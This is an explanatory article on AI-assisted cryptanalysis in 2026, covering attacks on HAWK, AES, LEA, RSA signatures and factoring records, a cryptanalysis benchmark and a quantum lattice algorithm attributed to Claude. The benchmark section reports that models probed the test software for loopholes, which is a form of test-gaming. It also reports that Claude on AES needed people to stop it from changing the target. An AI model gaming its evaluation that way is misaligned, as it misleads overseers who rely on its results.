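If the LEA result holds up, it is a much larger advance than the one on AES. It turns an attack that nobody could ever carry out into one that needs about 17 gigabytes of encrypted data. Anthropic can also test it by choosing a random key and recovering it. But LEA has had less scrutiny than AES, and the attack reaches only 13 of its 24 rounds. In July Anthropic was still working out how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and whether it extends to 14 rounds. It released no paper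 on either cipher with the announcement, but said it planned to publish the full LEA results. It also mentioned improving attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than tenfold.

### How often models succeed

CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea of how often such attempts work. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, collected 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly losing candidates from four NIST competitions. People had already published practical attacks on 49 of them. Nearly all of the other 142 had no published practical attack, so the researchers also created up to three weakened versions of each, labelled easy, medium and hard.

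The model gets a scheme's source code and has to write a program that breaks the scheme. A separate environment holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the attack model allows. The benchmark runs the program against new keys, so a lucky guess or a stored answer doesn't count. In tests where guessing would be right half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. Each model had two attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

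| Model | Known practical attack | Easy version | Medium version | Hard version | Full strength, no practical attack known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 17% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 4% |

Together, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength (last column), but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in their design, and neither had become a NIST standard. Of the other 12 breaks, ten exploited bugs in the reference code and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

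SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. One version skips its initial scrambling step when the message and the accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests one encryption of an empty message and one of a single block can learn the cipher's whole internal state after a single scrambling step. The attacker can then reverse that step and read off the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack. Earlier published attacks worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data.

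KINDI is a lattice-based scheme for exchanging keys. Schemes like it usually re-encrypt each message they decrypt and reject the ciphertext if the result doesn't match it. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time, because they had a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. A slightly altered ciphertext can give the same key, and an attacker can gradually learn the secret by observing which alterations change the key.

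Fluri and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to choose most of the reduced parameters for the weakened versions, and its choices sometimes introduced unintended weaknesses. Eight or nine of each model's successes came from these weaknesses. Excluding those successes, Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easy versions but only about eight of the hard ones, and the other models broke roughly one hard version each.

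### Where the models got stuck

The models usually identified the right weakness even when they failed. Most often, they failed because they couldn't turn it into a working program before time ran out. Some tried to recover the whole key when forging a single message would have been enough. Others passed the problem to a SAT solver that never finished. On a weakened version of the cipher Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly concluded that it needed a differential or meet-in-the-middle attack, then went back to the solver. No model broke SIKE, even though a fast attack on it had been published.

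When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 did this most, sometimes sending hundreds of automated requests in a single attempt. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and reported that the attack had failed.

High scores on schemes with published attacks could come partly from memory. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. A team led by Alex Biryukov had published an attack on AIMer's main component in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attack applies when the same secret is used with many different public settings. The team's simpler method needs about 109 settings, while Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 each found a method that needs only about 24. But none of the models found the paper's main idea, a more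 powerful method that uses matrices of polynomials.

The benchmark doesn't cover every leading model of the time because the safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests. Fluri and colleagues could use Mythos 5 only because they collaborated with Anthropic.

### Agents outside Anthropic

At the WAC 8 workshop in August, Saarinen presented new attacks on McEliece keys. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published these keys as a contest in 2023, labelling each with the approximate number of bits of work a brute-force attack would take. By the deadline in May 2024, the highest label on a broken key was 83. Saarinen's AI experiments led to an extension of a recent attack by Tobias Hemmert, which uses linear algebra instead of trial and error to find secret directions in a space computed from the public key. The extension broke five more keys, with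 labels from 129 to 252.

The labels are a poor guide to how hard a key is to break with this method. The 252-bit key took about six minutes on a laptop, while the 129-bit key took four and a half hours on a server. The method works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen does not count it as evidence against the standardised Classic McEliece.

He also worked differently from Anthropic. He says nobody can reliably get an advanced result from a single prompt. To test the claimed polynomial-time attack on HAWK, he used perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days, built the program in small steps and had models from different companies check each other's work.

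For the hash collisions they announced in November, Liu and colleagues spent less than 1% as much on language models as Anthropic spent on its attack on either HAWK or AES. Their agents also cut the work for a six-round collision in a wider version of Keccak from about 2^50 to 2^38.5 operations, though the SHA-3 standard uses 24 rounds.

Liu and colleagues encountered the same reluctance as Anthropic's researchers. Their models tended to abandon an approach when a published paper described it as blocked, even if the obstacle applied only to that paper's version. One of their agents therefore questions such claims and suggests fresh starts. People chose the targets, supplied the computers and occasionally suggested another way to look at a problem. The team used commercial and freely downloadable models, and found the downloadable ones more reliable because safeguards on commercial services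 often interrupted the work.

### Known tools or expert research?

Anthropic says its results show that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Matthew Green sees the HAWK attack as known tools applied more thoroughly, and the AES attack as only a modest improvement on work from 2013.

The HAWK paper supports Green's description of the ingredients. Replacing x with −x is a standard symmetry, and the two main algorithms came from Ducas and from van Gent and Pulles. Saarinen says that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients well. Other people were also getting close to an attack. Cong Ling told the NIST forum that his group had published a related method at the Eurocrypt 2026 conference that might have led to a weaker attack on HAWK.

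But the experts had not combined these pieces. According to Straznickas and Weis, earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only one symmetry, complex conjugation. NIST wrote in its May report that the existing techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK. Claude's attack also needed a new proof, because Ducas's argument that his algorithm always makes progress fails for the new lattice. Like the great factoring algorithms, the attack was more than ordinary work even though it used no new mathematics. Anthropic's claim about HAWK seems fair.

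The claim is harder to defend for AES. The attack is clever and improves on a 2013 figure that nobody had beaten at that amount of data, but it doesn't reduce the total effort of breaking seven rounds. Claude also needed people to stop it from giving up, looking for easy attacks or changing the target. Experts usually make those decisions themselves. Anthropic describes the attacks on HAWK and AES as its strongest so far, but doesn't say how many other schemes Claude tried and failed to break.

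## What has AI added to attacks on RSA?

In the autumn of 2026, researchers published several results on RSA, most of them with help from AI. Some reduced the computation needed for particular attacks, but none brought the complexity of factoring below L(1/3), which the number field sieve reached around 1990.

| Month | Result | Kind of advance | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Forging textbook RSA signatures without factoring the key | New algorithm, with a lower constant c | Nothing |
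| September | Factoring RSA-260 and RSA-896 | Engineering | Helped write and tune the software |
| November | Extending the forgery to signatures with fixed padding | New algorithm | Agents worked with cryptographers |
| November | Factoring many 1,024-bit keys together | Better constant | Agents worked with cryptographers |
| November | A better proven bound on factoring time | Proof of a running time that the old algorithm already seemed to have | Wrote the proof after one prompt |

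### Forging signatures without the private key

An RSA public key contains an exponent e as well as the product n. A valid signature on a number m is any number s for which s^e leaves remainder m when divided by n. Suppose n is 187 and e is 3. The owner, who knows that 187 = 11 × 17, signs 2 as 161 and 3 as 75, because 161³ leaves remainder 2 and 75³ leaves remainder 3. Anyone can multiply these two signatures and divide by 187 to get the remainder 107. Since 107³ leaves remainder 6, 107 is a valid signature on 6 that the owner never made.

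Cryptographers call this unprotected version "textbook" RSA. Most real software adds padding, which is extra data that stops such products from being valid signatures.

A random 1,024-bit number almost never splits into small primes, so multiplying signatures isn't enough to forge one on a real message. In September, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria got around this with a version of the number field sieve, building on a 2007 idea by Antoine Joux, David Naccache and Emmanuel Thomé. The attacker first needs temporary access to an oracle, meaning a device or service that signs any number sent to it. A long computation then extends the collected signatures to a large set of building blocks. The attacker can then express any new message in terms of these blocks, much as index calculus uses small primes with known logarithms. The attacker never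 learns the modulus's prime factors or the private key.

Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the number of operations at four key lengths:

| Key length | Factoring the key | Forging with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

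According to *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, the computation required is close to that of the special number field sieve, Pollard's original version for numbers such as 2^512 + 1. The constant c is about 1.526 for that sieve and 1.923 for the general one. At 1,024 bits, the formula gives a saving of 18 bits from this difference, roughly in line with the 15 in the table.

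The researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key. Their oracle was a commercial hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on request, and they sent it 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) queries. The main computation took 1,380 core-years, spread over five months on a university cluster, and each later forgery takes about 180 more core-years. Factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years.

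AI had no part in this work. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote all the code by hand and used no graphics processors (GPUs). One of them, Nadia Heninger, said that these tools would "almost certainly" make the attack even cheaper.

The attack threatens few systems, because the two standard padding schemes for RSA signatures don't provide the oracle it needs. One exception is Privacy Pass, a protocol that Apple and Cloudflare use to let people pass online checks without revealing who they are. Its server provides the oracle because it signs numbers it cannot read. But an attacker would have to request about 2^43 tokens, which Heninger compares to a day of Cloudflare's traffic, and most operators change their keys regularly.

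### What DeepMind's agents added

In November, Google DeepMind announced two more results from work with researchers at UC San Diego and Inria. One applies to signatures with fixed padding, where the signer puts the same data in front of every message.

A small example shows why this protection can fail. Suppose n is 8,051 and the signer accepts only four-digit numbers that start with 70. An attacker wants a signature on 100, which the signer would refuse. But 100 × 7,075 leaves a remainder of 7,063 when divided by 8,051, and both 7,075 and 7,063 start with 70. The attacker gets signatures on those two numbers and divides the second signature by the first, modulo 8,051, to get a valid signature on 100.

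This works because the attacker controls half of the digits. Each of the two numbers has 100 possible values, which gives 10,000 pairs, slightly more than the 8,051 possible remainders, so the attacker has a good chance of finding a suitable pair for any target. With only one free digit in each number, there would be 100 pairs, and the attacker would nearly always fail. At real key sizes, finding the pair is a two-dimensional lattice problem, which a computer can solve almost instantly.

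The agents may have used a different construction, but their result has the same threshold. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, they proved that once an attacker controls about half of the signed block, forging a padded signature is no harder than forging one without padding. Ordinary RSA signatures are much safer because the variable part of the block is a hash of the message, whose value the attacker can't choose freely.

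According to the same article, the attack is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one on 1,024-bit keys. In a test on an already solved RSA-1024 problem, it used 3.5 times less processor time than the earlier solution, and less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. These figures are consistent if the test repeated the September computation. Dividing 1,380 core-years by 3.5 gives about 390, and 1,600 times that is about 630,000, which is within the estimated range for factoring.

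If so, most of the 1,600-fold gain comes from the September algorithm, which needs about 460 times less computation than factoring. The agents made it 3.5 times faster and showed that it also works against fixed padding. This real extension of the attack came less than two months after the original. Even the improved attack would take hundreds of core-years, despite the article's headline about decryption "in seconds".

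It is less clear how much of this the agents could have done alone. The article credits the agents with both results and says that specialists supervised the tests. Kovacs also says the agents worked with cryptographers, but neither account separates the experts' ideas from the agents'. The experts came from the two institutions behind the September attack, so the agents probably had excellent guidance on which problems to try.

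### Factoring many keys together

DeepMind's other November result reduces the computation needed to factor many keys of the same length. The number field sieve tests two numbers for each pair a and b. The first is a − bm, and Don Coppersmith pointed out in 1993 that several keys can share the same m. An attacker can therefore search once for the pairs that make a − bm smooth, store them, and test only the second number for each key.

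By the usual formulas, the shared search takes about 2^91 operations for 1,024-bit keys. Each key then takes about 2^74, compared with 2^87 for factoring it separately. The shared search would save work overall after about 14 keys, although the attacker would need to store an enormous number of pairs.

The agents' method reportedly reduces the average computation needed to factor each further 1,024-bit key 30-fold, or by about 5 bits, compared with earlier techniques. It also improves the asymptotic complexity, which suggests a smaller constant c. If the comparison is with factoring each key separately, each further key would take between 17,000 and 33,000 core-years. An attacker would need a large collection of valuable 1,024-bit keys to make the method worthwhile, and standards bodies have discouraged keys of that length for years.

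Neither result makes 2,048-bit keys breakable in practice. They are about a billion times as hard to factor as 1,024-bit keys, so reducing the work 30-fold makes little difference. The argument about fixed padding should also apply to longer keys, which would reduce the work of forging a 2,048-bit signature to about 2^90 operations under the same conditions. That is still 33 million times the work required at 1,024 bits. Even if the agents' speedup also applied at 2,048 bits, a million processor cores would need about 13,000 years.

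### Proving how long factoring takes

On 25 November, Google published six mathematics papers that it attributed to Cogentic, a system of agents based on its Gemini 4 model. A 54-page paper among them contains the claimed improvement to the 1992 bound on factoring time. According to Exame, Google's researchers built the system and gave it an initial prompt, and it then produced the proof and a Lean version without further human input. Google had not yet released the Lean files, so outsiders could not check the proof by machine.

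The usual estimate for the number field sieve treats the numbers the sieve tests as random, but they come from polynomials. For example, x² + 1 is never a multiple of 3 or 7, but is a multiple of 5 twice as often as a random number. Such effects seem to balance out well enough for the estimate to work. A proof has to show that they do for every number someone might want to factor, or else be about a different algorithm that doesn't need the assumption, such as Dixon's random-squares method.

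In L-notation, the 1992 bound is L(1/2, 1) and Cogentic's is L(1/3, 105). At 2,048 bits, ignoring the smaller terms, the old bound is about 2^146 operations and the new one about 2^6,382. Even trial division is certain to finish within 2^1,024 divisions. By these formulas, the new bound is better than the old one only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits.

A proof of the usual estimate for the number field sieve's running time would leave attackers with the same program, running at the same speed. It would matter to mathematicians, who want to know why the sieve works, and its methods might have other uses.

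### New records with the old sieve

The factoring records of 2026 were practical advances. The names of the RSA challenge numbers are confusing because, as Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, some are named after their length in decimal digits and others after their length in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits. RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits, and is slightly larger than a separate number called RSA-270.

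| Number | Bits | Date | Who | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | Boudot and colleagues | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu, Cognition | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis, Anthropic | About 30 GPU-years |

Lu announced his result by posting one of the two factors on X, which anyone could check with a single division. He joked that he had used only pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* at first reported that he seemed not to have used AI. His technical account, published six days later, indicated otherwise.

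He had used the number field sieve, with a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, the free software behind the 2020 record. The main change was to collect relations and do the linear algebra on GPUs. Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation.

Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the program collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and ended with a matrix of about 656 million rows. Collecting relations took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days, choosing a polynomial took 643, and the linear algebra took 467. The main computation lasted about two weeks and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu says he ran it on spare capacity at no marginal cost, though a commenter on Hacker News objected that busy chips use more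 electricity than idle ones.

Lu estimates that he made collecting relations about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art, equivalent to removing a little over 3 bits of security. Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation, or 8,100 core-years. By that estimate, each GPU replaced about 600 of the processor cores used in 2020. This comparison doesn't separate the benefits of better code and faster hardware, or show how much slower the work would have been without Devin.

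Weis also adapted CADO-NFS to run on GPUs, with Claude's help. He used up to 2,048 of them over ten days, on computing capacity that would otherwise have been idle. Claude's contribution was to the software, and Weis did not need a new factoring algorithm. The formula for the number field sieve implies that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, or about 35 GPU-years. It took about 30, which supports this account because the computation was only slightly more efficient than the one for RSA-260. Lu went on to factor RSA-270 on 12 November.

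The same formula gives a rough estimate for longer keys. Factoring a 1,024-bit number should take about 30 times as much computation as factoring RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. That is a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs and would cost about $28 million at the price per GPU-year in Lu's estimate. The true cost could be higher, because the linear algebra is hard to divide among so many processors. Still, a large company or a government could probably factor a 1,024-bit key with existing methods. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

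AI's main effect may be to let more people carry out such attacks. Six specialists set the 2020 record, while Lu and Weis each announced theirs alone. If agents can do much of the programming, more organisations with spare GPUs could attack old keys. Even a further tenfold gain from better software would do little to threaten 2,048-bit keys.

### The polynomial-time rumour

On 24 November, Scott Aaronson commented on his blog that he had repeatedly heard rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic had "Factoring in P", meaning a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He said he didn't know whether the rumours were true and that they might have changed in the retelling. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later crossed out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. On 27 November, he wrote that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release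 a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, but that it would not put current systems in immediate danger. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing the RSA claims by 30 November. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the result Anthropic was about to publish, said it did not concern RSA. That result was the quantum algorithm for lattices. By early December, no laboratory had published, or publicly claimed to have, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers.

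## What does the AI-found quantum algorithm for module lattices show?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices and said that an unreleased Claude model had found it. As the lattices grow in a particular way, the algorithm's running time rises much more slowly than researchers had expected. This is the closest result so far to an AI system finding a new algorithm for the problems behind public-key standards. At the key sizes in use, however, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks.

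### Finding short vectors

In two dimensions, the way to find the shortest arrow in a lattice is to keep subtracting whole copies of the shorter arrow from the longer one. For the arrows (7, 14) and (4, 9) from the earlier example, it takes three steps:

1. Subtract (4, 9) twice from (7, 14), which leaves (−1, −4).
2. Add (−1, −4) twice to (4, 9), which leaves (2, 1).
3. Add (2, 1) to (−1, −4), which leaves (1, −3).

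No further step makes either arrow shorter, so (2, 1) is the shortest.

In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász extended this idea to any number of dimensions. Their algorithm, LLL, runs in polynomial time, but the vector it finds can be longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. These vectors were still short enough to break several early public-key schemes. Claus-Peter Schnorr began developing BKZ, the block-based method described earlier, in 1987. It finds shorter vectors than LLL, and most of its running time goes into processing the blocks.

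Sieving is the fastest method for large blocks. If two vectors have the same length and the angle between them is less than 60°, their difference is shorter than either. Two random vectors in d dimensions are that close with probability roughly (3/4)^(d/2), so a sieve needs about (4/3)^(d/2), or 2^(0.2075d), vectors before most have a partner. Comparing every pair takes the square of that, 2^(0.415d). The 2016 sieve sorts the vectors by direction and compares only those that point roughly the same way, which reduces the time to (3/2)^(d/2), or 2^(0.292d). An attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM needs blocks of about 400 dimensions, which by this formula take about 2^117 steps each.

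Quantum computers could speed up sieving, but it would still take exponential time. A recent improvement described in *quantum sieving breakthrough* lowered the exponent of one kind of quantum sieve from 0.3098 to 0.2846, which removes about 10 bits of security at 400 dimensions.

### Ideal lattices and module lattices

Describing a general lattice in four dimensions takes four vectors, or 16 numbers, but a structured lattice needs fewer. For example, the vector (3, 5, 2, 1) can be written as the polynomial 3 + 5x + 2x² + x³. Multiplying it by x and replacing x⁴ with −1 gives (−1, 3, 5, 2). Doing this twice more gives (−2, −1, 3, 5) and (−5, −2, −1, 3). All four vectors have the same length, and anyone can reconstruct the whole lattice from the first.

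An ideal lattice is one that this operation maps into itself. The polynomials belong to a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, where xⁿ equals −1 and the degree n is a power of two. In a module lattice, each vector consists of k polynomials side by side, where k is called the rank, so the lattice has kn dimensions. ML-KEM uses degree 256 at all three security levels and raises k from 2 to 3 to 4.

The structure saves a lot of space. ML-KEM-512 has a public key of 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, a scheme built on unstructured lattices, needs 9,616. ML-KEM is still much larger than older elliptic-curve schemes. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts a key exchange at 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768 and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve scheme.

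In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post on the blog of the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) explains that the most practical attacks treat a structured lattice as if it were an unstructured one of the same size. Cryptographers have long worried that someone would find a way to use the extra symmetry of structured lattices.

### Earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices

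Some of that worry came from a series of quantum algorithms published between 2014 and 2017. They start with ideal lattices in which every vector is a multiple of a single generator. A quantum computer can find a generator in polynomial time, but the one it finds is usually very long. Multiplying it by a unit, a number in the ring whose inverse is also in the ring, gives another generator that may be shorter.

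The numbers a + b√2, where a and b are integers, show how this works. The number 1 + √2 is a unit because (1 + √2)(√2 − 1) = 1. Suppose the quantum computer returns 13 + 9√2, and we measure its size by a² + 2b².

| Divisions by 1 + √2 | Generator | a² + 2b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 + 9√2 | 331 |
| 1 | 5 + 4√2 | 57 |
| 2 | 3 + √2 | 11 |
| 3 | −1 + 2√2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 − 3√2 | 43 |

Logarithms turn the divisions into subtractions, so a short calculation shows that three is the best number. A ring of degree n has n/2 − 1 independent units, and choosing the best combination of them is itself a lattice problem. But for cyclotomic rings, mathematicians know a set of units that makes this second problem easy.

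In 2017 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the method to ideal lattices that need more than one generator. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the vector it finds can be about 2^√n times as long as the shortest one, ignoring smaller terms. At degree n = 1,024 that is about four billion times as long, which is far too imprecise to break an encryption scheme.

These algorithms also don't apply directly to Ring-LWE, the version of LWE with one polynomial instead of several. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reviews theorems showing that anyone who could solve Ring-LWE could also find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice. The theorems don't show the converse, so a good algorithm for ideal lattices would remove one reason for trusting Ring-LWE without breaking it. According to *Beyond LWE*, the quantum results matter for the foundations of these schemes but not, at this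 level of precision, for their concrete security.

### Two claims that failed

Yilei Chen's claim of April 2024 went much further because it covered lattices with no special structure. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to error. Combined with an earlier theorem by Oded Regev, the algorithm would have estimated the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. Nobody had even a subexponential quantum algorithm for that problem.

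Chen's method manipulated quantum states with a variant of the Fourier transform, the tool that Shor's algorithm uses to find hidden periods. The mistake was in the last step, where one operation should have produced a combination of far more vectors than Chen had written down. The rest of the argument depended on the shorter list. Chen left the paper online, hoping its techniques would be useful elsewhere, according to a correction quoted in *new lattice cryptanalytic technique* (Schneier, 2024).

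Experts disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Craig Gentry, who invented the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, thought that an attack that didn't work changed nothing. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) sided instead with Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, pointing out that people had spent decades looking for classical attacks on lattices but had done much less work on quantum ones.

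A second claim, about the dihedral coset problem, failed in August 2026. Regev had connected this problem to LWE. In it, a hidden number s links pairs of values. If s is 5 and the modulus is 16, one sample might combine 3 with 8 and another might combine 14 with 3. Measuring a sample gives only one of its two values, which reveals nothing about s, so a quantum algorithm has to combine many samples before measuring them. Daniel Simon claimed to do this in polynomial time. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that his algorithm discards information it would need, so repairing his proof cannot make the algorithm work.

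Meanwhile, people had found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for easier versions of the problem. Boucher, Fouque and Shen (2026), in *Cyclotomic Cosets*, extended a 2025 algorithm to more types of modulus. They stress that their version doesn't solve standard LWE in quasi-polynomial time, because it needs more samples than anyone knows how to make from an LWE problem. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) covers a related problem when the modulus has only small prime factors, whereas ML-KEM's modulus is the prime 3,329.

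### What the new algorithm solves

According to its title, Anthropic's main paper deals with integral lattices and with small-rank module lattices over a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. In an integral lattice, the dot product of any two vectors is a whole number. CIRG says the algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. This goes further than the work of Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski, which applied only to ideal lattices and did not solve Ring-LWE.

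Ignoring polynomial factors, the running time for rank k and degree n is

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, this is quasi-polynomial. But the running time is also exponential in a polynomial in k. Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes, calls this the most important new piece of information in the published paper. He thinks the consequences for encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve it.

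CIRG attributes the speedup to the algebraic structure but does not describe the algorithm's steps. Ryan likewise says that when the degree is extremely large, the ring's symmetry makes a module lattice easier to break than an unstructured lattice of similar size. He adds that the rank and the sizes of the modulus and errors strongly affect whether the attack works.

A theorem by Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo helps explain why the rank matters. They showed how to convert Module-LWE with k polynomials and modulus q into Ring-LWE with one polynomial and modulus q^k. For ML-KEM-512, this would raise the modulus from 3,329 to about 11 million and make the errors more than 20 times as large relative to the modulus. In theory, a fast method for Ring-LWE therefore has implications for Module-LWE, but each additional polynomial makes the converted problem larger.

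### What Claude did and what Lean checked

Anthropic credits the results to Claude. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the system as an internal research model. In its statement, CIRG doesn't say how much direction people gave the model or how many attempts failed first, so it is hard to judge how independently the model worked. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* suggests that AI helped connect ideas from previously separate areas of mathematics. If so, the discovery resembles many advances in factoring.

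Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a formal version of the main claims in Lean 4. That is a significant advantage over Chen's paper, whose error was in a calculation that people had to check by hand. A Lean proof of the complete theorem should rule out such an error, as long as the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

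Nobody can test the algorithm by recovering a key, which is how the attack on HAWK was tested. Keegan Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that the lack of suitable quantum computers makes such results difficult to check, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would take, and these estimates are less certain than a formal proof.

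### Why a better growth rate can mean a slower attack

A quasi-polynomial algorithm can be slower than an exponential one at every practical size. Suppose, for example, that a new method takes 2^((log₂ n)³) operations on a lattice of n dimensions, and sieving takes 2^(0.292n).

| Dimensions n | Sieving, 2^(0.292n) | Invented method, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^75 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^299 | 2^1,000 |
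| 4,096 | 2^1,196 | 2^1,728 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,392 | 2^2,197 |
| 65,536 | 2^19,137 | 2^4,096 |

The new method becomes faster at about 7,200 dimensions. At that size, each method takes about 2^2,100 operations, so nobody could run either.

CIRG's estimate that Anthropic's algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at the smallest key sizes already rests on assumptions that favour the attacker. 2^1000 has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have fewer than 120 digits. At n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, so the rank-dependent factor in the exponent must be well above 15 to match CIRG's estimate.

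How a scheme gets larger also matters. For a second invented example, suppose the algorithm takes 2^(k⁴ × (log₂ n)²) steps, and we double the number of dimensions from 512 to 1,024 in two ways.

| | Starting point | Double the degree | Double the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree n and rank k | 256 and 2 | 512 and 2 | 256 and 4 |
| Sieving in all kn dimensions | 2^150 | 2^299 | 2^299 |
| Invented structured attack | 2^1,024 | 2^1,296 | 2^16,384 |

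Doubling either the degree or the rank doubles sieving's exponent, so the two larger lattices are equally hard for sieving. The new structured attack's exponent rises by only about a quarter when the degree doubles, but becomes 16 times as large when the rank doubles. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping the degree n at 256, which makes the attack much harder than raising the degree would.

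FN-DSA, the planned NIST standard derived from Falcon, has two security levels, with degrees of 512 and 1,024. Ryan lists it as one of three standards whose security analysis the result could affect, and he recommends reassessing the strength of keys for all three. But he also says that degrees from 256 to 1,024 are much too small for the asymptotic speedup to matter.

Homomorphic encryption uses even larger degrees. A scheme might use Ring-LWE (k = 1) with a degree of 32,768. These schemes need such a high degree to make up for a very large modulus, and designers typically aim for only about 128 bits of security, so the new algorithm would have to take fewer than 2^128 operations to pose a threat. At this degree, n^(log₂ n) alone is 2^225, so the factor in the exponent would have to be below about 0.57.

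### The other three papers

According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. MeriTalk says the papers examine how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

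Both kinds of result can make a scheme more trustworthy without changing it. Cryptographers want a theorem showing that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve a lattice problem that has resisted attack for decades. Such theorems usually lose some precision. For example, a solver for one problem might yield only vectors n times as long as the shortest in the other. A theorem that loses less gives a stronger reason for trust. Better estimates of existing attacks help designers choose key sizes with less guesswork. CIRG agrees that the findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

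Anthropic also reported that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Claude tried, since a model that gives up early, as Claude did at first with AES, would also find nothing. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

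CIRG mentions recent theoretical classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's algorithm does not depend on these attacks.

### How experts and critics responded

Anthropic shared the findings with several future members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group has 21 members, including researchers from MIT and Stanford, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). It called the scale of the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for algorithms that are fast only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

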